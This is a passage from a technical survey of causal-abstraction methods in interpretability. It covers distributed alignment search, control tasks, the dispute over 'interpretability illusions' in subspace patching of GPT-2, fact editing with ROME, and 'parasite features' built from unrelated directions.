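In a control experiment, DAS did find linear variables in equally small networks that don't receive their own previous output as input. This suggests that small state size alone doesn't explain why DAS failed on the smallest recurrent networks. A study limited to rotations would therefore have missed what those networks were doing.

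Csordás and colleagues found the onion encoding with one specific formula, suggested by the gates, rather than a very flexible φ. This leaves much less room for a false fit than a RevNet does. Even so, both the linear and the onion interventions worked in the largest network, so the onion score alone doesn't establish which encoding that network uses. It's also unclear how often language models use similar encodings. The larger networks did have linear subspaces, and Csordás and colleagues think networks store symbols separately when there is enough room.

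The best-known non-linear example in language models is weaker evidence. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months. A rotation can isolate such a circle if the experimenter gives the variable two coordinates. If Monday is at (1, 0), Wednesday is two sevenths of the way round, at (−0.22, 0.97). Swapping both coordinates turns Monday into Wednesday, but swapping only the first gives (−0.22, 0), a point near the centre of the circle that doesn't represent any day.

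Engels and colleagues also reported that the circle represents time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and found otherwise. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, but pushing it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours.

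Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie on a circle. A linear map can easily capture these states. An interchange intervention on the whole plane is fairly safe because it copies a day the model has computed, whereas a point chosen halfway between two days may not represent anything in the model.

### Control tasks

Even when a linear map is appropriate, a researcher needs to know how much of its score it would have reached anyway. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this when probes were the main tool.

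One of their tasks was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as frequent as in the real task. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

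A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

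Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, carried the idea over to DAS. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks. In one, the base might be "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They patched a single direction in a Pythia model and measured how far this moved the odds from the base's word y_b to the source's word y_s:

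$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)}\cdot\frac{p^{*}(y_s \mid b,s)}{p^{*}(y_b \mid b,s)}\right),$$

where p is the model's probability before the patch and p* its probability afterwards. If "is" starts out nine times as likely as "are" and ends up nine times less likely, the score is log 81, or about 4.4. Zero means no effect.

For the control task, they replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give", then subtracted the score on this task from the score on the real one. They compared DAS with several other ways of choosing the direction, including a linear probe.

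| Pythia model | DAS, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, effect | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

DAS has by far the largest effect at every size, but in the larger models the probe is more selective. The benchmark takes the best position in each layer. At those positions in the largest model, DAS must have shifted the odds between "dog" and "give" by at least 7.5 on average, three quarters of its effect on the real words, even though no rule of English connects a plural subject to "give". So a linear map with one direction still allows many false fits, the problem that Sutter, Yao and colleagues attribute to parasite features.

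The comparison is a little unfair to DAS. A probe only learns to tell singular from plural, so it finds the same direction whatever the output words are and cannot exploit "dog" and "give". That direction sometimes pushes those words slightly the wrong way, which is presumably why the probe's selectivity exceeds its effect. Arora and colleagues themselves attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs in training.

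Hewitt and Liang's original control scrambled which inputs belong together. Arora and colleagues kept singular and plural apart and scrambled only the output words, so good selectivity on their control doesn't rule out that DAS could fit an arbitrary grouping of inputs. A thorough test would need both controls.

Randomness isn't a perfect safeguard either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although another test had suggested that it was the least able of the probes to learn a task by itself. The paper suggests that activations may carry the information the control task needs. If they identify the word, they also determine its random tag.

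A control therefore has to test for the specific shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good recent example, though again with probes. The probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Since states from early in the chain succeed more often, a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. All 50 probes did better than the second control, so they had learned more than position.

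Another control keeps the task the same but replaces the trained network with a randomly initialised one. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect at every stage of training they examined, including before training began. If an untrained network gets a high score, the same score on a trained network is poor evidence that it learned an algorithm.

Training can also make a false fit harder, as it did in the smallest Pythia models, so subtracting the random network's score as a fixed baseline would be a mistake. A random network also can't help a researcher decide which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

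### Accuracy against complexity

Instead of banning non-linear maps, one could charge for them. Sutter and colleagues list two proposals of this kind from the debate about probes, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov and by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (Pimentel also co-wrote the paper on the non-linear representation dilemma). Voita and Titov used description length. Applied to alignment maps, the idea is to count the bits needed to write down φ and add the bits needed to correct its predictions:

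$$L = L(\varphi) - \sum_i \log_2 p_\varphi(y_i).$$

Here yᵢ is the output the algorithm predicts for swap i, and p_φ is the probability the patched network gives it. The second term is the loss DAS already minimises, in bits.

Description length measures both a map's complexity and its errors in bits, but which map it favours can depend on how many swaps the experimenter generates. Suppose that a linear map gets 90 per cent of 10,000 swaps right on a task with two answers, and a RevNet gets nearly all of them right. If the patched network's output probabilities match its accuracy, the linear map's errors add about 0.47 bits per swap, or 4,700 bits in total. Description length then favours the RevNet if it takes less than about 4,700 extra bits to describe. With 100,000 swaps, that limit rises to about 47,000 bits, even though the network and the two maps are the same. With enough swaps, description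 length favours any lasting gain in accuracy, however complicated the map.

The length of φ depends on the code used to write it down. If we count parameters, two linear restrictions can have very different lengths. One direction in a layer of 1,024 neurons takes 1,023 free numbers to specify, while a 512-dimensional subspace takes 262,144. Sutter and colleagues swapped half the coordinates of a layer in their language experiments, while CausalGym uses a single direction, so "linear" covers restrictions of very different strength.

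Online coding avoids having to write φ down. One trains the map on a first batch of swaps, counts the bits needed to correct its errors on the next batch, adds that batch to the training data and repeats. Maps that need many examples therefore get higher totals. But the total depends on how well the training works, and Hewitt and Liang found that limits on probes affect tasks differently. Using fewer training examples made probes more selective for parts of speech, but for grammatical dependencies it badly reduced their accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way of restricting probes, didn't consistently help with either.

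Pimentel's approach plots the best accuracy at each level of complexity instead of reporting a single total. This would have helped with the And-Or networks, where linear maps distinguished the two algorithms but a RevNet did not. The full curve would include this evidence, which is missing from the RevNet scores alone.

If the curves cross, however, one must still choose how complex a map to allow. Suppose one algorithm scores 0.90 with a linear map and 0.92 with a RevNet, while another scores 0.80 and 1.00. The curves don't determine which algorithm to prefer. Ideally, φ would do only as much decoding as the network's own later layers do. Neither bits nor parameters measure this, because a recurrent network with the right gates can easily read an onion representation that no rotation can separate. Setting the right penalty for a map's complexity would require knowing a good deal about how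 the network reads its own activations, which is what the alignment was supposed to reveal.

### Constraints from theories of the task

Knowledge of the task could restrict the map without a measure of complexity. A 2025 position paper, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes linguistic theory as a source of explicit, falsifiable constraints, with case studies in phonology (the sound system of a language) and morphology (the structure of words). It argues that the current lack of constraints makes causal claims harder to reproduce and generalise.

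English plurals illustrate how such a constraint might work. The ending sounds like "s" in "cats" and "z" in "dogs", depending on whether the vocal cords vibrate in the sound before it. The same distinction determines whether the past tense ends in a "t" sound, as in "walked", or a "d" sound, as in "hugged". If a network trained on speech sounds has a variable for this distinction, an alignment map learned on plurals should also work on past tenses without retraining. There would be no reason to expect this of a φ that had merely found a way to produce the right plurals. One wouldn't expect the same result from a model trained only on text, where both plurals end in the letter s. The position paper proposes comparing models trained on phonemes, text and speech.

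The proposal is attractive because the theory fixes the prediction before anyone fits the map. But a network may solve a linguistic task in a way that no linguist has described, and the constraint would then reject a true account of how it does so. The proposal also depends on a good theory of the task, and no such theory exists for much of what language models do.

### Discovering the variables without a proposed algorithm

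Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level variables from the activations instead of starting with a proposed algorithm. They assume that neurons affect later neurons through a small number of hidden factors, each of which reads from some neurons and writes to others. They prove that if the network works this way, the factors form a causal abstraction of it.

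Many sets of factors could explain the same connections, so Saulus and colleagues add what they call the anchor assumption. Every factor must have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one that receives input only from it. For example, with neurons 1 to 3 in one layer and 4 to 6 in the next, one factor might read from 1 and 2 and write to 4 and 5, while another reads from 2 and 3 and writes to 5 and 6. Neuron 1 then influences {4, 5}, neuron 3 influences {5, 6}, and neuron 2 influences all three. No other neuron's set fits inside those of neurons 1 and 3, which identifies them as the sets the two factors write to. Likewise, the inputs to neurons 4 and 6 identify the neurons each factor reads from. Saulus and colleagues prove that with anchors, the connections determine the factors uniquely, apart from their order.

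This assumption is weaker than constructive abstraction, since neurons 2 and 5 can be shared, but it's still substantial. In the two-neuron network that rotates its input by 20 degrees, both hidden neurons carry both p and q, so neither is an anchor. Saulus and colleagues think a large network probably has some neurons that serve a single concept, but they don't test this.

The factors' values remain ambiguous, because any invertible relabelling of a factor explains the activations equally well. This ambiguity is less serious than that of an unrestricted φ, which can mix several variables, because a relabelling acts on one factor at a time. If we again assume linearity, so that each factor is a linear function of the neurons it depends on, only its scale and zero point remain ambiguous.

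On artificial data with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the functions into the factors, the functions out of them, or both were linear. As a baseline, Saulus and colleagues mixed the factors with random rotations. In the settings they report in detail, the correlations were still 0.58 to 0.70 with mixing, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 without it. The method works, but its margin over the baseline is smaller than one would expect from the 0.83 average alone.

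They then applied it to five small networks trained to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers recorded all 96 hidden neurons, on ordinary inputs and while overwriting one neuron at a time, and learned three factors for each network. The table compares several properties of the number with the factor that matched each one best. The second measure, the randomised dependence coefficient, also detects non-linear relationships.

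| Property of the number | Correlation | Randomised dependence coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The networks clearly have a factor for evenness, which nobody specified in advance. The evidence for the other properties is less convincing. Every multiple of 6 is even, so evenness and divisibility by 6 have a correlation of 0.45. A factor that matches evenness at 0.80 should therefore match divisibility by 6 at about 0.36 even if it contains nothing else relevant, and the observed value is 0.37. The dependence coefficient of 0.55 does suggest that some factor carries more than evenness. But the sum of the digits, which the textbook method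 needs, scores barely higher than divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task.

Saulus and colleagues call these results difficult to interpret and point out that the networks may use another method that works only up to a million. Without a proposed algorithm, researchers cannot force the activations to fit one they favour, but they still have to guess what the factors mean. Saulus and colleagues leave to future work the experiment that would matter most for causal abstraction, which is to change a discovered factor and see whether the network's answer changes as predicted.

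## The dispute over illusions in subspace patching

Restricting φ to rotations rules out the lookup tables, but it lets DAS choose any direction in a layer's activation space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this is too much freedom, because swapping the value along a direction can produce the predicted output even if the network never uses that direction. They called this an interpretability illusion. The developers of DAS rejected the argument and the term "illusion". Their main counterexample relies on a small calculation that does not apply to the test Makelov and colleagues ran.

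### How two idle directions make a working one

Let v be a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and let h_b and h_s be a layer's activations on the base and the source. Patching along v gives

$$h^{*} = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v.$$

The product v·h is the value of the activations along v. Patching this value is the distributed interchange intervention from the first section, with a single coordinate for the variable.

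The patch can change the output only if the two inputs' activations differ along v and changing the activation along v affects the network's later computation. Both conditions hold if the network stores the variable along v. Makelov and colleagues noticed that they can also hold when v combines two unrelated directions, one causally disconnected and one dormant. The activations differ along the disconnected direction, but it lies in the null space, so the next computation ignores it. Changing the activation along the dormant direction would affect the output, but its value there is nearly the same on all ordinary inputs.

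Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect. Patching along their sum, rescaled to length 1, measures how far the inputs differ along the disconnected direction and adds half that difference along the dormant one. If the patched direction v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where the two are mixed equally.

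Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. It turns the input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output.

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Now patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead. The base has the value 1/√2 along this direction and the source has 5/√2, so the patch adds

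$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (2,2,0).$$

The hidden state is now (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds the base's value of 1. The two patches give the same output for every other pair of inputs too, so both directions have an IIA of 1.00. Checking whether the patched state is natural does not distinguish them either, because no input produces (1, 0, 5) or (3, 2, 1).

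### A direction for name order in GPT-2

To test whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and the IOI task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

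Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11, known as name movers, use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these groups, but Wang and colleagues found it contributes very little. If DAS could find a direction for name order there, that direction would be a good candidate for an illusion.

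This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a weight matrix W maps their activations to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The null space of W therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. The directions perpendicular to the null space make up the row space, and only the component of the activations in the row space affects W's output.

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for name order in the MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences. Each base sentence differed from its source sentence only in the order of the two names at the start, so a successful patch makes the model answer with the repeated name, which is the wrong answer for the base sentence.

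They measured success mainly by the logit difference D, the logarithm of the odds of the correct name over the repeated one. It averaged about 3.5 before patching, or odds of 33 to 1. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is

$$\mathrm{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D}.$$

Zero means no effect, 100 per cent means the model no longer favours either name, and anything higher means it favours the repeated one. They also reported the share of patches that made the model predict the repeated name, which is the IIA for this task. To find out what each direction depended on, they split it into its null-space and row-space parts and patched along each part separately.

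| What is patched | MLP, FLDD | MLP, IIA | Residual stream, FLDD | Residual stream, IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations at that location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, the learned direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, but most of this effect disappears without the null-space part. Patching the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, the learned direction keeps most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues remove the null-space part. (Later heads between them read every direction of the residual stream, so "null space" there means only what three name movers ignore.)

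They also found that the residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among the heads and MLPs, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as signalling name order wrote different values to the residual-stream direction depending on the order of the names. DAS can therefore find a direction that the network actually uses.

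The MLP's ordinary output depended only weakly on name order along the direction that matters to the name movers. After patching, this dependence was strong and reversed. Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by the patch to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the trained MLP did, so DAS could produce the effect without anything the MLP had learned about name order.

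A larger subspace gave a similar result. With 100 dimensions in the MLP, DAS reached an FLDD of 62 per cent and an IIA of 13 per cent. Patching the null-space and row-space parts as separate directions reduced these to 17 and 2 per cent. In the residual stream, the same change had little effect, with FLDD going from 190 to 200 per cent and IIA from 89 to 86 per cent.

Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's weights can write to any direction of the stream, so there will be a dormant direction that affects the relevant one. The hidden neurons also preserve much of the information in the stream, including within the null space. In one test, a linear regression on the hidden neurons recovered an average of 71 per cent of the variance along randomly chosen directions of the stream.

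### Changing a fact without finding where it is stored

Their other experiments used factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model. From the first 1,000 entries in a dataset of facts, they kept those the model recalled correctly and formed 40 pairs across eight kinds of relation. For a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Colosseum is in Rome", they used DAS to find a single direction in an MLP. Patching along it from the Colosseum prompt should make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location.

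These patches had strong effects in many layers. The effects disappeared when Makelov and colleagues patched only the row-space part, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. The pattern was the same as in the IOI task, but stronger.

They then connected these patches to fact editing, which changes the model's weights permanently. In ROME, an editing method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, one replaces an MLP's output weights W with

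$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top},$$

where a and b are vectors chosen so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. If x stands for the MLP's hidden activations, the edit adds (b·x)a to its output. A patch along v adds (v·h_s − v·h_b)Wv. Both interventions compute a single number from the activations and add a fixed vector multiplied by that number.

Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch of this kind, an edit of the same form as ROME's makes the same change to the MLP's output at the patched word. Unlike the patch, the edit also affects every other word, but in their experiments this made little difference to the predictions. They also approximated ROME edits with interventions on a single direction, and the two closely matched in layers 20 to 35. Removing the null-space part of those directions almost eliminated the effect, reducing the rewrite score, which is 1 when the model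 gives the new answer a probability of 1, to below 0.001.

They conclude that a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. This could explain the earlier finding that ROME also works in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. They don't regard the edit as illusory, since its purpose is to change the model. They measured only the new answer and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, and did not check whether related facts changed as they should.

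### Does the third unit fail the same test?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond on behalf of DAS, and the group includes all five of its developers. They begin by splitting v into its null-space part v_n and its row-space part v_r. If Δ is the difference h_s − h_b, the patch changes the next layer's input by

$$Wh^{*} - Wh_b = (v_n\cdot\Delta)\,Wv_r + (v_r\cdot\Delta)\,Wv_r.$$

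The first term comes from a difference between the inputs that lies in the null space. Patching along v_r alone removes this term. As Wu and colleagues understand the definition, a direction is illusory if its effect is much smaller without this term.

They apply this to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct direction. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the unit's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into

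$$v_n = (0,\,-0.4,\,0.8), \qquad v_r = (0,\,0.4,\,0.2).$$

The activations for x = 1 and x = 5 differ by (4, 0, 4). The null-space term adds 3.2 to the output and the row-space term adds 0.8. Patching along the whole direction therefore gives 5, but patching along v_r alone gives only 1.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that a test rejecting the third unit can't be a good test for illusions.

The arithmetic is correct, but the patching formula requires v_r to have length 1, and its length here is 0.447. Since v_r appears in the formula twice, once to measure the difference between the inputs and once to set the change to the hidden state, the effect is only 0.447², or 0.2, of what it should be. Rescaling v_r to length 1 gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The inputs differ by 4/√5 along this direction, so the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

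The same calculation for the mixed direction completes the comparison.

| Direction | Patch along the whole direction | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction does better than the correct one. With rescaling, both pass, as would any other direction that isn't entirely in the null space. This network has only one output, so its row space is a single line. The row-space part of any such direction lies on that line, and patching along it replaces everything the output depends on.

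Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching the subspace spanned by the row-space part. Such a patch doesn't depend on the length of the vector that spans the subspace, so their procedure corresponds to the last column. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts, but say that this makes the illusory effect of the third unit even larger. The rescaling instead reduces the difference between the two patches from 3.2 to zero.

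They may have rescaled both parts of v inside the null-space term, which increases that term from 3.2 to 8. But the rescaled parts no longer add up to v, so the term no longer measures the difference between patching along v and patching along its row-space part.

The counterexample therefore fails, but the toy network doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' test either, because the mixed direction also passes. The rescaled test could distinguish the two directions if the row space had two dimensions. Suppose the network had a second output that copied the second hidden unit, and so was 0 on every ordinary input. The row-space part of the mixed direction would then be the second unit alone, and patching it would replace 0 with 0 and leave the main output at 1. The third unit would lie entirely in the row space, so patching it would still give 5.

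The test can be informative in GPT-2 Small, whose MLP has a row space of up to 768 dimensions. Scaling can't explain the result either. The reported fall in FLDD from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent was measured after rescaling the row-space part of the MLP direction, which had a length of about 0.75. If the effect is roughly proportional to the change that patching makes to the activation, FLDD without rescaling would have been even lower, at about 7.6 per cent.

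The fact-editing comparison is more vulnerable to the objection. Makelov and colleagues' formula for it uses the row-space part without rescaling, so the rewrite score's drop to below 0.001 may be partly because that part is short.

### What overlap with the null space can show

Wu and colleagues make a more general argument that doesn't depend on the value 1.8. The toy network's states all lie on the line (x, 0, x), which need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next weights. Activations in larger networks will also usually vary in directions that the next computation ignores. A direction that carries a real signal can therefore overlap with the null space, as the third unit does, so a null-space component is not by itself evidence of an illusion.

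Makelov and colleagues look at overlap and also test whether the effect persists without it. But they acknowledge a deeper problem, that the toy network's labels depend on the choice of axes. If one rotates the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes an axis, the input travels to the output along this axis, a second axis is disconnected, and the third is dormant. In the new coordinates, the original third unit is the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

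Wu and colleagues use another rotation, in which the network computes x − x + x. Replacing either the first or the last term with the source's value gives the source's output. They treat this as multiple abstraction, where the network copies its input in two ways and both descriptions are correct. For the toy network alone, their view is hard to dispute, because the only reason to prefer the third unit is that the network was drawn with those units.

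In a transformer, a rotation like this would have to mix the neurons of an MLP with the residual stream that bypasses it. Makelov and colleagues treat the boundaries between components such as heads and MLPs as meaningful for an explanation because researchers have found that these components perform different functions. This assumption is reasonable, but it comes from other research on transformers, not from the definition of causal abstraction.

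### Whether a score of 4.2 per cent is a finding

The reply objects to the IOI experiment mainly because DAS found almost nothing in the MLP. The patches there had an IIA of 0 to 4.2 per cent, while GPT-2 Small gets about 91 per cent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found an IIA of 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream, close to the original results. They would interpret the MLP result as a failure to find relevant structure.

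They also object to the FLDD. If a patch reduces the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50 per cent even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed. This is a fair warning about the measure, but it doesn't describe the experiment, where the odds on the correct name start at 33 to 1. A 46.7 per cent reduction in the logit difference lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. The model still gives the correct name, but with much less confidence.

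Makelov and colleagues expect a low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) because several heads share the signal. One component rarely changes the answer by itself, but three with an effect of this size would.

The reply's own results support this. When Wu and colleagues applied DAS to the attention heads of layer 8 one at a time, the IIA was 0 per cent for every head, including the two that Wang and colleagues had found to carry name order. Even together, those two heads scored less than 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the information is spread across heads. If so, a low IIA can't show that a component is irrelevant, and the MLP direction's 4 per cent is higher than either head's score.

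However, the objection does limit what the experiment shows researchers who use IIA, because anyone who required a high score would have rejected the MLP direction as an explanation of how the model represents name order. The IOI result shows that a patch can have a substantial effect through a component that normally contributes very little, but it isn't an example of a false explanation with a high IIA in a language model.

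The factual-recall patches did change the answer, but Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. The implied algorithm is merely "return the source's answer", and a direction learned this way would probably not work for other facts. Wu and colleagues are right that this method can't show how a model represents facts in general. It is still relevant to ROME, where researchers also edit one fact at a time and may be tempted to infer where that fact was stored.

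Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the IOI result, because the test sentences had new names and wording. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, says that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote this version.

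### An unused pathway or two that cancel

Patching the entire MLP had almost no effect on the answer. This may be because the MLP plays no real part in the task, or because it contains two subspaces that both carry name order but normally cancel each other out, as the first two terms do in x − x + x. In the second case, patching along one of the subspaces would disrupt this cancellation and reveal an existing pathway.

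Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule out cancellation, but they consider it unlikely. By their argument, a similar direction should exist in every MLP between the relevant heads, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained signals that cancelled almost exactly. The best evidence for their view is the experiment with random weights, in which DAS found a direction with a larger effect than in the trained MLP, even though the weights had not been trained to cancel anything.

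Wu and colleagues would call such a direction a discovery about the network's latent causal structure, even if better experiments confirmed that the network hardly uses it in ordinary runs. That view is defensible for studying what an experimenter can make the network do. But if the aim is a faithful explanation, the evidence favours Makelov and colleagues, because the patch in the MLP works mainly by sending a signal that the MLP hardly sends in ordinary runs.

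Subspace patching can still be useful. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream, where every earlier component's contribution to a word has to pass through the patched activations, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read it. Comparing the patch with one on the whole component is another check that takes little compute. The null-space test is narrower, since it only detects directions that depend on activity the next computation ignores.

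## Features assembled from unrelated directions

The illusions that Makelov and colleagues described depend on activity in the null space, which the next computation ignores, so removing that part of a direction can expose them. In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues describe false variables that don't need a null space. An alignment map can combine a direction that separates the inputs with a direction that steers the output. Swapping activity along this combination then produces the predicted outputs even if the network never connects the two directions. The map can be linear, so ruling out non-linear maps doesn't solve the problem.

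### A gender feature that changes the verb

In English, the gender of "man" or "woman" determines a later "he" or "she", and the number of "key" or "keys" determines a later "is" or "are". Gender doesn't affect the verb, so "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both continue with "is". A false algorithm for these sentences would produce a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one.

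Sutter and colleagues consider a copy of a competent language model with one neuron added to a layer. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original on every input. But if a map combines this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number, swapping the combined coordinate between "man" and "woman" can change the verb.

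The added neuron lies in the null space, but in a real model the gender direction could be one that the model uses for pronouns and not for verbs. The steering direction could be the one that plural subjects normally activate, whereas in Makelov and colleagues' illusion it is dormant on ordinary inputs.

For a variable in a causal model, let f(x) be its value, 0 or 1, on input x, and let g(x, v) be the output when the variable has the value v. Let h be the layer's activations. A unit vector d is a discriminative direction if, for some threshold δ_d > 0, d·h > δ_d for every input with f(x) = 1 and d·h < −δ_d for every input with f(x) = 0. A unit vector t is a steering direction if, for some threshold δ_t, the network outputs g(x, 1) whenever t·h > δ_t and g(x, 0) whenever t·h < −δ_t. A feature found with the map is a parasite feature if the map uses d to move activations along t, and d and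 t are causally independent in the network.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for gender and one for number, and the network produces a plural verb if the number activation is above 1 and a singular verb otherwise. The base is a masculine subject at (−1, −2) and the source is a feminine one at (1, −2). Both subjects are singular, so the network produces a singular verb for each.

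An invertible linear map re-expresses the layer in two new coordinates, gender and (number − 2 × gender). The base becomes (−1, 0) and the source becomes (1, −4). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 0). In the original coordinates, this patched state is (1, 2), because number is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The verb is plural, as the false algorithm predicts. A plural feminine subject such as "the women" might produce the same state, so a check for unnatural states could miss the problem.

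Any invertible linear map that gives the variable one coordinate produces a patch of the form

$$h^{*} = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1,$$

where r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between the inputs and w is the direction along which it writes the change. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2). The inputs differ by 2 along r, so the patch adds (2, 4).

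A rotation fails here because it must read and write along the same unit-length direction, so it can't amplify the difference it reads. As with the earlier illusion, the effect is largest at 45 degrees, but even at that angle the patch raises number only from −2 to −1, and the verb stays singular.

### The theorem and an assumption it needs

Sutter and colleagues prove that suitable linear maps exist whenever the layer's geometry meets a separation condition. Let M be the largest size of t·h on any input, and let the gap be the smallest distance between the size of t·h and the threshold δ_t. Let the spread be the largest difference along d between two inputs with the same value of f. If d and t are not parallel and

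$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{M+\delta_t}{2\,\delta_d},$$

the theorem states that the algorithm made from f and g is an abstraction of the network under some invertible linear map.

The intervention in the proof reads along d and writes along a mixture of d and t. When d and t are perpendicular, the mixture is d + λt, and λ sets how strongly a difference in the input affects the output. Inputs with different values of f are more than 2δ_d apart along d, so λ has to exceed (M + δ_t)/2δ_d to push every state past the threshold on the other side. Two inputs with the same value of f can differ slightly along d, so λ also has to be small enough that swapping them doesn't push the state across a threshold. The separation condition allows a λ that meets both requirements.

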